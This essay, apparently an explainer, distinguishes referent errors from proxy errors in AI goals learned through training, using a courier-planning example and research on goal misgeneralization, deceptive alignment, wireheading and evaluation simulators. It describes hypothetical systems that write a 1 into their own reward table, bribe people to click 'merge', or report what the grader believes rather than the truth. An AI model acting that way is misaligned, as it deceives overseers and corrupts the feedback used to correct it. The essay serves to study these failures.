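# Referent errors and proxy errors in learned goals

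## Two ways a learned goal can be wrong

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training rather than from explicit instructions. Developers choose a measure of success, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on that measure. Because nobody writes the goal into the system directly, it can score well throughout training and still pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

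A learned goal can be wrong in at least two ways. In a *referent error*, the system accurately follows a definite target, but the wrong one among several that would all have earned the same scores in training. In a *proxy error*, it follows a feature that merely tended to accompany what the designers wanted. Neither name is an established term, but the ideas go back mainly to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced much of the vocabulary that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) uses for goals that arise during training. The distinction matters in practice because collecting more training data of the same kind helps with many proxy errors but not with referent errors.

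### What training selects

Suppose an assistant plans deliveries for a small courier firm. Each evening it receives a list of addresses and proposes the next day's plan. A human dispatcher marks the plan good or bad, and software converts good to 1 and bad to 0. The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning, which uses this number as the *reward*. The training algorithm adjusts the system's internal parameters so that behaviour that earned high rewards becomes more likely. The dispatcher is the *grader*, the person, program or model whose judgement sets the reward. The *intended target* is what the designers want the assistant's goal to track, in this case parcels arriving on time.

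Nothing in this loop inspects the assistant's reasons. The algorithm has plans and marks to work with, and that is all it has. Hubinger and colleagues express the point in two lines. Let θ stand for the system's parameters and π for a policy, that is, a rule for choosing actions. O_base is the objective that the training algorithm scores, and O_mesa is the goal that the trained system itself uses to choose. On the simplifying assumption that the system finds the best policy for its own goal:

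π_θ = the policy π that maximises O_mesa, given θ

θ* = the parameters θ that maximise the expected O_base of π_θ

The goal O_mesa appears only in the line for π_θ. Training scores only the policy and does not check the goal that produced it. The paper's toy example is a maze in which every door is red. An agent that earns 1 for reaching a door could have learned "reach a door" or "reach something red", and both goals earn the same score in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent would go to different places depending on which goal it had learned.

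A more recent account, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describes training as selecting among "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward. Patterns that aim at reward itself can gain influence this way, but patterns that aim at anything closely tied to reward will do nearly as well. In the post's words, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that patterns with quite different aims can all produce the best-scoring behaviour in training and then lead to radically different outcomes in use.

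The *learned goal* is what the trained system steers toward, whatever the designers wanted. It need not involve a desire, or even an explicit representation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Hubinger and colleagues are stricter and apply their term only to systems that search internally through options and rank them by a stored objective. The looser sense is enough to define both referent errors and proxy errors.

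*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether 108 small agents had settled goals outside the situations they trained on. Each agent had learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, or one and then another. The researchers then placed two objects in the maze at once and recorded which the agent reached first, over 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs. Nothing in training had constrained these choices. Brown and Young gave every object a single score per agent and fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. These were simple networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and a language model may be less consistent. Still, the result makes it reasonable to speak of a goal that training produced but did not fully determine.

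A *distribution shift* is a change between the situations seen in training and those the system meets later. *Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit of an unintended goal after such a shift, by a system that behaved well in training. Shah and colleagues show it with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, the agent was accompanied by a scripted bot that always took the right order, and it learned to do the task almost perfectly. The researchers then swapped in a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This second failure is a loss of ability, so it does not count as goal misgeneralization. It also reduced the score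 less, since an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the wrong bot ended far below zero.

### Built-in goals and pointer goals

Information about the training objective can enter a system by two routes, an idea the 2019 paper credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the first, training adjusts the goal itself. After enough updates, "parcels arrive on time" would become the standard by which the delivery assistant ranks plans. Hubinger and colleagues call this process internalization and the resulting system *internally aligned*.

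Alternatively, the assistant can learn the objective as a fact, working out what its job is from instructions and from which plans succeed, just as it works out which streets flood. It can know the objective without pursuing it. A system with some other aim might use the knowledge only to behave well until training ends, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. But training might also change the system's goal so that it refers to this knowledge, and then the system pursues the objective as it understands it. The paper calls such a system *corrigibly aligned*, borrowing a word for systems that accept correction from their programmers. A goal of the form "whatever X is" or "whatever X wants" is a *pointer goal*, and the system's own knowledge supplies its content.

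Suppose the firm decides that fuel costs now matter as much as punctuality. An assistant with punctuality built in carries on as before until someone retrains it. An assistant whose goal is "whatever the dispatcher wants" changes its plans as soon as it learns of the decision. Pointer goals are attractive because of this flexibility, but a pointer's *referent*, the thing in the world it picks out, may not be what the designers had in mind. "Whatever the dispatcher wants" could pick out the outcome the dispatcher hopes for, the dispatcher's approval of the plan, or the mark that records the approval.

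In the 2019 definitions, the pointer is aimed at the training objective, which the paper notes need not match the programmers' intentions. In the delivery firm, the training objective is the mark. An assistant that was corrigibly aligned in the paper's sense would have a steady pointer aimed at the wrong thing, because it would pursue good marks when its designers wanted punctual parcels.

In a later post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, Hubinger corrects the paper's treatment of corrigible alignment as mostly a kind of success. He distinguishes cases where the pointer is robust from cases where it is aimed at "some sort of non-robust proxy", and calls the latter *corrigible pseudo-alignment*. This is the closest published precursor to the referent error, but it is defined as a failure relative to the training objective, whereas a referent error is a departure from the intended target.

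A commenter on the post asked what counts as pointing, and the question remains unresolved. Suppose a model is stored as 10 billion bits, and flipping 100 of them would leave it just as capable but make it pursue a very different objective. Those 100 bits might be a pointer into the model's knowledge or part of an internalized goal, and this description is not enough to tell which. A behavioural test gives a partial answer. If changing what the system believes about X changes what it pursues, its goal depends on its knowledge of X in the way a pointer goal should. A referent error does not strictly need a pointer, since training could build "the dispatcher approves" into the goal directly. Pointers make the error easy, though, because one short phrase can have several referents.

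### A thousand deliveries

Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks. In each task, the assistant submits one of several plans, at least one of which would get every parcel delivered on time. The dispatcher is experienced and judges every plan correctly. Here are four goals the assistant might have learned.

The assistant might pursue parcels arriving on time, as intended. It might pursue the dispatcher's belief that they will. That belief was accurate in every training task, but it can be wrong, for example when a bridge closes and the dispatcher has not heard. It might pursue the recorded mark, which matched the belief in every training task but would not if the dispatcher clicked the wrong box, or if the assistant gained access to the table where the software stores the marks. Or it might pursue short routes, which are usually quick. In 960 of the 1,000 tasks, the shortest plan was also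 punctual. In the other 40, it ran past a school at closing time or through a street market, and the parcels came late.

An assistant earns 1,000 good marks whether it pursues punctual parcels, the dispatcher's belief, or the mark itself. The belief and the mark are *candidates*, targets whose pursuit would have earned the same reward as the intended target throughout training. An assistant that pursues short routes earns 960 good marks, an average reward of 0.96 instead of 1.00. Each of the 40 tasks on which it earns no good mark is a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which two possible goals require different behaviour.

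The short-route assistant loses more reward as data of the same kind accumulates, 400 units after 10,000 tasks and 4,000 after 100,000. The shortfall also shows up early, because with disagreements in 4 percent of tasks, the chance that 100 tasks contain none is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7 percent. The assistant that pursues the dispatcher's belief loses nothing, even after a million tasks, as long as the dispatcher keeps judging correctly. The same is true of the assistant that pursues the mark, so in both cases the training algorithm has no loss to correct.

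A proxy can survive training even if it loses reward, because real training stops when performance is good enough, and a loss of 0.04 may be good enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. In the paper, rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal favor different actions, and ε is the largest shortfall from the best possible average reward that still counts as adequate training. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that simply pursues the proxy counts as adequately trained, but it does badly wherever such situations are common. The policy can lose at most 1 in each of these situations, so its average loss in training is at most α. For the delivery firm, α is 0.04, so the short-route goal can survive training if ε is 0.05 but not if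 ε is 0.01. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

The arithmetic also assumes that the assistant can do better than its proxy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. A language model of half a billion parameters was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only for correct answers, but each question came with a suggested answer from "another person". In different runs the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. After 1,600 questions, the models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When suggestions had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, the effect was close to zero. Suggestions that were right only half the time were probably enough because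 a model too weak to do the sums gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing and half by following the suggestion. An assistant that cannot predict traffic may likewise gain reward by choosing short routes, despite the 40 failures, because it lacks the skill to avoid them.

A fifth possibility makes it impossible to tell the two errors apart by counting. Suppose that in all 1,000 tasks the plan whose vans left the depot earliest was also punctual. An assistant that pursues early departure earns 1,000 good marks, as many as one that pursues punctual parcels. Then the firm starts taking parcels from a night train that arrives at nine. Vans that leave at seven miss these parcels, which are then delivered late.

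Early departure had a perfect record, but it is much more like short routes than like the dispatcher's belief. It is a property of plans that coincided with punctuality while conditions stayed the same. A perfect record also doesn't prove that early departure and punctuality always coincide, even under the old conditions. If early departure failed in an average of 3 in every 1,000 tasks, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in a run of 1,000.

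### Definitions

Telling the errors apart therefore requires answering two questions. The first is whether training contained a distinguishing case, one where pursuing the learned target would have reduced the reward. The second is whether the learned target is a link in the process that produced the reward or a feature that accompanied the intended target.

A *referent error* occurs when the learned goal accurately tracks a target that is a link in the process that produced the reward, and no training case counted against that target. The dispatcher's belief and the recorded mark are both targets of this kind. A *proxy error* occurs when the learned goal tracks a feature that was correlated with the intended target in training. The correlation may have been imperfect, as with short routes, or perfect, as with early departure. In the best-known real case, agents rewarded for reaching a coin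 in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been.

| What the assistant pursues | Good marks in 1,000 tasks | Distinguishing case in training? | Relation to the intended target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels arriving on time | 1,000 | – | The intended target itself | None |
| The dispatcher's belief | 1,000 | No | Link in the reward process | Referent |
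| The recorded mark | 1,000 | No | Link in the reward process | Referent |
| Early departure | 1,000 | No | Feature that went along | Proxy |
| Short routes | 960 | Yes, 40 | Feature that went along | Proxy |

A link is a step between the plan and the reward that can change the reward while the plan and the traffic stay the same. The dispatcher reads a plan, forms a belief about it and gives it a mark, which becomes the reward. The belief and the mark are both links. Route length and departure time are not, because they cannot change unless the plan does, however much they influence what the dispatcher thinks. A copy of the mark in a monthly report is not a link either, because changing it does not change the reward. *The behavioral selection model* describes a close parallel, a system that pursues the reward number stored in its log files. Training favours this system as long as it can raise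 that number only by doing its task well. Once it can edit the logs, it can satisfy its goal without earning any real reward, and training selects against it. By contrast, editing the number that the training algorithm uses would raise its real reward.

The relation between the targets matters because it determines whether a case that distinguishes them penalises the wrong goal or the right one. Suppose the firm adds a task like the night-train one to its training set. The dispatcher knows about the train and marks the early plan bad, so the assistant that pursues early departure loses reward. Now suppose the firm adds a task in which a bridge is closed, which the assistant knows from a traffic feed but the dispatcher does not. One plan crosses the bridge and will fail, though it looks fine to the dispatcher. The other takes a detour that will work but looks like a waste of an hour. The assistant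 that pursues the dispatcher's belief submits the bridge plan and earns 1, while the assistant that pursues punctual parcels submits the detour and earns 0.

A distinguishing case therefore helps against a referent error only if the grader knows the truth in that case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume a reliable reward signal in the situations that separate the goals, but concede that in practice reward functions may go wrong in exactly those situations. If the dispatcher's mistakes do enter the training record, aiming at the belief is rewarded more than aiming at the intended target. This is the more familiar fault of a flawed reward, which Shah and colleagues call *specification gaming* and distinguish from cases where all the feedback was correct.

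The distinction between referent errors and proxy errors is still not perfectly sharp. One can argue that the dispatcher's belief is only an unusually good proxy for punctual parcels, in which case both are the same kind of error.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

The idea that several goals can fit one training record has a formal version. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train a system to report honestly what it believes, and for that purpose they define *goal-environment ambiguity*. Their definition has three ingredients. M* is the training environment, a causal model of how the facts in it depend on one another. S is the set of distributions available for training, where each distribution σ says how circumstances vary: which streets are busy, how many parcels come in, and so on. U and Ũ are two goals, written as functions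 that assign a value to each outcome. Write Opt_σ(U) for the set of policies that achieve the highest expected value of U when circumstances follow σ. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

Opt_σ(U) = Opt_σ(Ũ) for every σ in S.

This means that under every set of circumstances that training covers, the same policies are best for both goals. In the delivery firm, U is the mark, because the mark sets the reward, and Ũ can be punctual parcels. As long as the dispatcher judges correctly in all the circumstances in S, the policies that are best for marks are also the ones that are best for punctual parcels. In the paper's similar example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels, all of them right, to say whether pieces of code are correct. It could have learned to predict either which code is correct or which label the engineer would give, and these predictions differ on code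 with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Whether an environment is ambiguous depends on S, the set of training circumstances. If S included the closed bridge, the environment would no longer be ambiguous between marks and parcels. Ambiguity also has no degrees. A policy that pursues short routes earns 96 percent of the available reward, but it loses 40 tasks in 1,000, so it is not among the best policies and the environment is not ambiguous between short routes and the mark.

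In one respect the definition asks for more than a wrong goal needs in order to survive. Suppose two plans would both be punctual and one is shorter. An assistant that pursues short routes must choose the shorter plan, while an assistant that pursues punctuality may choose either. The two sets of best policies differ, so there is no ambiguity in the formal sense, but the short-route assistant has lost nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a one-sided condition that covers this. A training situation is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

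Opt(proxy) ⊆ Opt(true goal).

In such a situation, training never discourages pursuing the proxy, which is enough to make the proxy a candidate for the learned goal.

Ambiguity between two goals is harmless if they agree everywhere, because they are then for practical purposes one goal. Friedl and colleagues therefore add the condition that Ũ *substantially diverges* from U, which means that in some circumstances every policy that is best for Ũ is very poor by the standard of U. When an environment is ambiguous between goals that diverge in this way, training that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The paper's impossibility theorems extend this result to honesty, even where the training feedback was flawless.

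### The lamp and the button

A training record can hold clues beyond the actions and rewards considered so far. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which such a clue makes no difference. An agent can press a button, which always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and the reward depends only on the lamp.

An agent whose goal is lamp light and an agent whose goal is button presses both press the button as often as they can. They behave identically and earn identical rewards, so the two goals are indistinguishable in this environment. The second agent still makes a proxy error, as defined above, because pressing the button comes before the light and plays no part in how the light becomes reward.

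But the ten-second delay shows that the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so anyone who studied the timing could conclude that the lamp is what counts. Training as described does not use this information, because it selects agents by their output, which is the same whichever goal they have. A record can thus contain *evidence* about which goal is intended without containing a *distinguishing case*, and only a distinguishing case changes which agent scores higher.

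Shah and colleagues found something similar in a working system. Their agents moved about a grid where eating apples increased their reward and colliding with monsters reduced it. Shields gave protection but no reward. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and collecting shields made sense. In a test of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Its training data had included rewards for apples and none for shields, so the information that only apples were rewarded was available. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

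The delivery firm example has a delay similar to the ten-second one, but here the timing points to the wrong referent. The dispatcher marks each plan in the evening, and the reward follows at once. The parcels arrive the next day. A system that could reason about the timing would conclude that its reward depends on the mark and that the parcels have no effect on it. This would not change the goal of an assistant with punctuality built in, but an assistant with a pointer goal such as "whatever I am scored on" would take the mark to be what its goal refers to.

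Some trained models do act on beliefs of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers causally affect its behaviour. The experimenters fine-tuned models on invented documents in which two authorities had conflicting preferences, then observed whose preferences the models followed. Intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training, often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers.

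## How a goal comes to point at the wrong target

Developers don't write pointer goals into models, so these goals must come from training. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares the goals that could lie behind flawless behaviour in training and describes one way training can produce a pointer goal. During that process, the pointer can settle on the wrong referent.

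### From rules of thumb to a pointer

Early in training, a system has learned little about the world or its task, and it picks up rules of thumb that happen to raise its reward. The delivery assistant might learn to avoid the ring road at eight, serve the far suburbs first and keep routes short, without learning a general concept of punctuality. Hubinger's example is the CoinRun agent, which learns that moving right is good and develops a rough coin detector that influences its choice of actions. The detector makes mistakes, and in a varied enough environment those mistakes reduce the agent's reward.

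Meanwhile the system builds a model of the world, because almost any task goes better with one. The delivery assistant learns the streets, the drivers' habits and how the dispatcher judges plans. Improving the rules and improving the world model both bring diminishing returns, so Hubinger expects training to improve them side by side. If one improves faster, he expects it to be the world model. At the time of the talk, developers of language models used far more computing power on pretraining, which mostly teaches a model about the world, than on the fine-tuning that shapes its goals.

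At some point the assistant knows more about what earns a good mark than its rules of thumb capture. Hubinger calls this gap an overhang. Suppose the rules produce a good plan in 960 of 1,000 tasks, while the assistant's knowledge of the dispatcher would be enough to pick a good plan in 995. Refining one rule, say by adding an exception for school closing time, might gain 5 tasks, while using the knowledge to choose the plan would gain 35. The training algorithm favours changes that raise reward the most, so it strengthens the connection between the knowledge and the choice. Hubinger expects that a new circuit that uses the world model will do better than the old rules and gradually replace them.

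The system now has a pointer goal, and pursues whatever its knowledge of the world identifies as the aim of its training. Hubinger thinks training is more likely to take this route than to perfect the rules before the system understands that it is being trained. He considers deceptive alignment even more likely, since a system with an unrelated long-term goal would also use its knowledge to get through training. All of these claims rest on reasoning about how training works in general, and no experiment supports the claim that the swap itself occurs. By 2022, researchers had found coin detectors inside game-playing agents, but Hubinger told his audience that nobody knew how to extract a system's rules or its world model.

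### What the pointer picks out

After the swap, the training algorithm still has to make the goal refer to a particular item in the system's knowledge, and several items may serve equally well. Hubinger lists a few: whatever a certain computer has stored, whatever a certain person says, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. In the delivery firm, these all match as long as the same dispatcher sits at the same desk, follows the owners' orders and enters the marks correctly. If the pointer is slightly off, training adjusts it only when the difference shows and the system loses reward. Hubinger expects this to take many separate corrections.

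He compares the system to a duckling. A duckling hatches with a simple pointer to its mother, "the first thing I see", and its eyes supply the details. This works for most ducklings but fails for one raised by a human. That duckling could learn everything there is to know about ducks, including which one laid its egg, and still follow the human, because its pointer picked out the human. In the same way, greater knowledge only makes a system with a misplaced pointer better at finding the referent it already has. The system can come to understand exactly what its designers meant and still have no reason to act on it.

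By the definitions given earlier, some of the pointers on Hubinger's list would be referent errors and others proxy errors. The stored marks and the dispatcher's verdicts help produce the reward, but the chair does not, since a visitor who sits in it doesn't change how plans are marked. An assistant that obeys whoever sits there has a pointer goal, but the goal points to a feature that merely accompanied the right person.

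A listener asked whether the reward signal might be easy to point to. Hubinger was doubtful. "The reward" could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of particular transistors, and both are hard to describe using the concepts a system has for understanding its surroundings. People and their instructions, by contrast, are already part of that understanding. He was also assuming very varied training, in which developers could change the bits in the computer while keeping the human instructions the same, and see which the system follows.

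A more tangible part of the reward process may be easier for a learning system to latch onto. *Reward button alignment*, a post about hypothetical systems that learn somewhat as brains do, considers a system that watches a person press a button just before each reward. Because the press is conspicuous and reliably precedes the reward, the post argues that a few such experiences would make the system want the button pressed, much as a few doses can hook an animal on a drug. An abstract aim such as being helpful is harder to latch onto. This fits with Hubinger's doubts about transistors, because the system can perceive a button on a video feed. In an exchange where neither side had experimental evidence, one commenter questioned whether the desire would stay attached to the button as the system became more capable, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug or to find a better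 one. The reply was that people have many competing drives, which the proposed set-up would remove beforehand.

### A chain of candidates

The button is one link in a chain that begins with what the designers want. The delivery firm's owners want parcels to reach customers on the promised day and write an instruction to that effect. The dispatcher judges each plan by the instruction and presses a button, and the software stores a number for the training algorithm to read. The wish and the instruction come before any plan, but they still influence the reward, because the dispatcher would mark the same plan differently if the owners rewrote the instruction.

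| What the assistant pursues | A break that separates it from the link before | What the assistant then does |
|---|---|---|
| What the owners want | – | Follows the owners' current wishes |
| What the instruction says | The owners start to care about fuel and forget to update the instruction | Ignores fuel |
| What the dispatcher judges to be good | The dispatcher has not heard that a bridge is closed | Sends vans to the bridge |
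| The button press | After ten at night, the dispatcher presses "good" without reading | Submits careless plans late |
| The stored number | The assistant gains access to the table of marks | Writes in a 1 |

While the chain is intact, judging a plan by any of the links gives the same result, so any of them could be the goal's target. A chain that stays intact in training is weak evidence that it will stay intact in later use. Suppose each of the four connections between the links fails independently in 1 of 10,000 tasks. The chance that all four hold throughout 1,000 training tasks is 0.9999 to the power of 4,000, or about 67 percent. If 100 firms then each give the assistant one task every evening for a year, it handles 36,500 tasks, and the chain breaks in about 15 of them.

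The training algorithm uses only the stored number at the end of the chain. When the dispatcher misjudges a plan, the mistake carries through to the button press and that number. The reward then matches every link from the judgement onward, but not the instruction or the wish. If errors like this follow a pattern that the assistant can learn, they push its goal toward the end of the chain. To push it toward the start, someone has to notice the error and correct the number.

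Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes changes to computer programs. Human programmers compare pairs of changes, and these comparisons train the system. Someone then clicks "merge" to add the good changes to the program. The system ends up with the goal of having people click "merge", and for a long time the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Once it understands its own situation, it steals money and bribes people to click, whatever the code does. This is technically a proxy error, because the comparisons determine the reward and the click is only a by-product of them. If the click itself had determined the reward, it would have been a referent error with the same consequences.

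### Whether evidence can settle what the reward is for

Hubinger assumed that developers can separate the machinery from the message by changing one and keeping the other. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent which learns its goal from observation can never make that separation completely. They analyse an idealized agent that plans in an unknown environment and must infer its goal from its observations. Its designers send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the state of the world or by the sending of the reward itself.

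Call these hypotheses W, for the world, and S, for the sending. In the delivery firm, W means that rewards are for punctual parcels and S that they are for the arrival of a good mark. As long as the chain is intact, both predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds where they began:

P(S | data) / P(W | data) = P(S) / P(W)

An agent that started out thinking W nine times as likely as S still thinks so after 1,000 tasks. But it could run an experiment by arranging for a bad plan to get a good mark. The reward would then arrive, which S predicts and W does not. Any reward the agent receives has been sent, so "no observation can refute" S. If an agent believes S, it has an incentive to take over sending its own reward, which researchers call *wireheading*.

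The argument rests on different assumptions at different stages. The ambiguity matters only if the agent thinks of S and does not begin with an overwhelming bias toward W. The initial bias matters most, since ordinary training data cannot change the relative odds of S and W. To act on S, the agent also needs the means to interfere. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, notes that a system with a restricted set of actions may lack those means, while one with internet access has many more. The paper's gravest conclusion, that such an agent would outcompete humanity for resources, further requires that the agent could defeat people who tried to stop it, but a referent error can occur without that ability. Cohen sees the assumptions as places to intervene. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*,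 he asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid them.

The agent in this argument weighs evidence about its goal, which a trained system might not do. The argument therefore applies most directly to a system that already has a pointer goal, such as "whatever my reward is for", and still has to work out what the reward is for.

### True answers and expected answers

Friedl and colleagues reach a related conclusion about systems that answer questions. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. Christiano and two co-authors posed this problem in 2021. A fact is *latent* for people who cannot observe it directly. For example, a drone might stream its laser measurements to a human operator who cannot read them. Both have the same data, but the drone can make much better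 guesses about the size and distance of the objects around it. Developers cannot directly reward correct answers about latent facts, because the reward can depend only on what the developers observe.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is what the agent considers most likely. An ignorant agent's honest answer can therefore be false. A capable agent with enough information guesses correctly, so its honest answers are also truthful, and developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. However, the agent may not be honest on questions whose answers developers can't check.

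Lemma 1 states the risk that comes with goal-environment ambiguity: if training may output any agent that behaves optimally in all training circumstances, it may output one that elsewhere pursues a divergent goal Ũ instead of the training objective U. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that does whatever is best for Ũ in all circumstances.
2. Because of the ambiguity, everything it does in training is also best for U, so it passes training perfectly.
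3. Because the goals diverge, there are circumstances outside training in which it does very badly by the standard of U.
4. Training has no preference among agents that pass, so it may produce this one.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. U rewards true answers, and Ũ rewards answers that match the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the two goals are indistinguishable in training, and training may produce what the paper calls an *evaluation simulator*. In the example of the engineer who labels code, if a program has a flaw that the engineer would miss, an honest agent reports it, while an evaluation simulator calls the program correct because the engineer would.

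Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what the agent can observe, differs from its best guess about the truth. If an engineer mislabels one program in ten at random, the mistakes are not learnable, because nobody can predict them, and true answers still match the labels more often than any others. If an engineer always overlooks one recognisable kind of flaw, the mistakes are learnable, and only a false answer earns the reward for programs with that flaw.

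Theorem 5.1, which establishes what every optimal agent must do, is stronger than Theorem 5.2, which establishes only what training *may* produce, not how often. The crucial assumption of Theorem 5.2 is indifference, which the paper defines to mean that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either agent. Real training algorithms are biased toward some goals over others that fit the data equally well, and if developers understood those biases, the theorem would no longer apply. It also doesn't apply to methods that inspect more than behaviour.

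Other assumptions make the setting simpler than real training. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and the evaluator has an accurate model of how the world works, which the paper calls too optimistic. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's decision not affect anything in the environment that bears on its reward. This excludes agents that win over the evaluator by persuasion or tamper with the records, so the theorem predicts a wrong referent even for an agent that cannot manipulate its evaluator.

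### When the candidates disagree

Hubinger expected training to correct a misplaced pointer, while Theorem 5.1 predicts that training will select a misplaced pointer. Both can be right because they assume different training records. The outcome depends on whether the intended target and the grader's view ever disagree in training, and on which of them the reward follows when they do.

| In training, the intended target and the grader's view | Goal that earns more | Source of any remaining error |
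|---|---|---|
| never disagree | Neither | The data leave the goal open |
| disagree, and the reward follows the intended target | The intended target | Cases that training did not cover |
| disagree, and the reward follows the grader | The grader's view | The reward itself |

If the two goals never disagree, as in Theorem 5.2 and the delivery assistant's 1,000 correctly judged tasks, both earn full reward. Something other than reward then has to determine which one is learned.

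The reward can follow the intended target when the grader is wrong only if it draws on information the grader lacked. The delivery firm could wait a day and use delivery receipts to correct the dispatcher's marks. An assistant that pursues the dispatcher's belief would then lose reward whenever a bridge closed unannounced. Hubinger assumes corrections of this kind when he has developers change the bits and keep the instructions. But the reward now depends on the receipts too, so "whatever the receipts record" becomes another possible referent. It would no longer match punctual parcels if drivers began to sign for parcels they had left in the van. Each correction can rule out one wrong referent, but the corrected reward still has to reach the system through some channel, which is the difficulty that Cohen and colleagues identify.

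If the reward depends on the grader's approval instead, pursuing the intended target earns less. Suppose a bridge is closed in 10 of the 1,000 tasks, and each time the dispatcher approves the plan that crosses it and rejects the detour. The assistant that pursues the dispatcher's belief earns 1,000 good marks, and the one that pursues punctual parcels earns 990. Training now discourages the pursuit of punctuality, just as it discouraged the pursuit of short routes, and more data of the same kind makes this worse.

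When training rewards the dispatcher's mistakes, the fault is in the reward, not in generalization. Shah and colleagues distinguish an ideal objective, which the designers have in mind; a design objective, which they actually build into training; and a revealed objective, which best describes how the system behaves. Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design objective and the revealed one. There is no such gap here, because the assistant does what was rewarded, both during training and afterward. The gap is between what the designers wanted and what they rewarded. When the dispatcher judged every training task correctly, the marks contained no error but were consistent with more than one goal. The learned goal can be the dispatcher's belief in both cases, but the first firm needs better marks and the second needs more informative tasks.

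It can be hard to tell which of these happened. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained mostly innocent questions, for which an informative answer was always right, so the training did not distinguish being informative from being informative only when harmless. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model learned what they rewarded. One of its developers guessed that the raters had disagreed among themselves, which does not settle the question.

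### The agent that followed its partner

The sphere-visiting agent described earlier, which followed a misleading partner and was penalized repeatedly, is an early controlled case of a goal that points at the wrong target. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the failure emerged unintentionally from separate work on agents that learn by imitation. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, describe how they built and trained the agent.

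Each episode placed the agent in a new landscape with coloured spheres that had a hidden cyclic order, which the agent could follow in either direction. It received 1 point for entering the correct next sphere, lost 1 for entering a wrong one, and got nothing for re-entering the sphere it had just left. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right 1 time in 12. A scripted partner that knew the order appeared and disappeared during the episode, so the agent had reason to watch and remember the partner's route. Training also made the agent predict the partner's position, which taught it to pay attention to the partner, but the agent never received points for following the partner.

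Shah and colleagues tested the agent in 32-by-32-metre worlds with obstacles and five spheres. Its partner, which now stayed for the whole episode, was an expert, a bot that moved at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. With the anti-expert, the agent did far worse than a policy that acted at random.

Two further tests by Bhoopchand and colleagues show how much the agent depended on what it had seen. In 1,000 trials the partner demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and every full circuit the agent completed went in the direction shown. When the partner demonstrated a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating it alone. The researchers found this unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. While the partner was present in training, "go where it goes" and "visit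 the spheres in the right order" had always called for the same behaviour.

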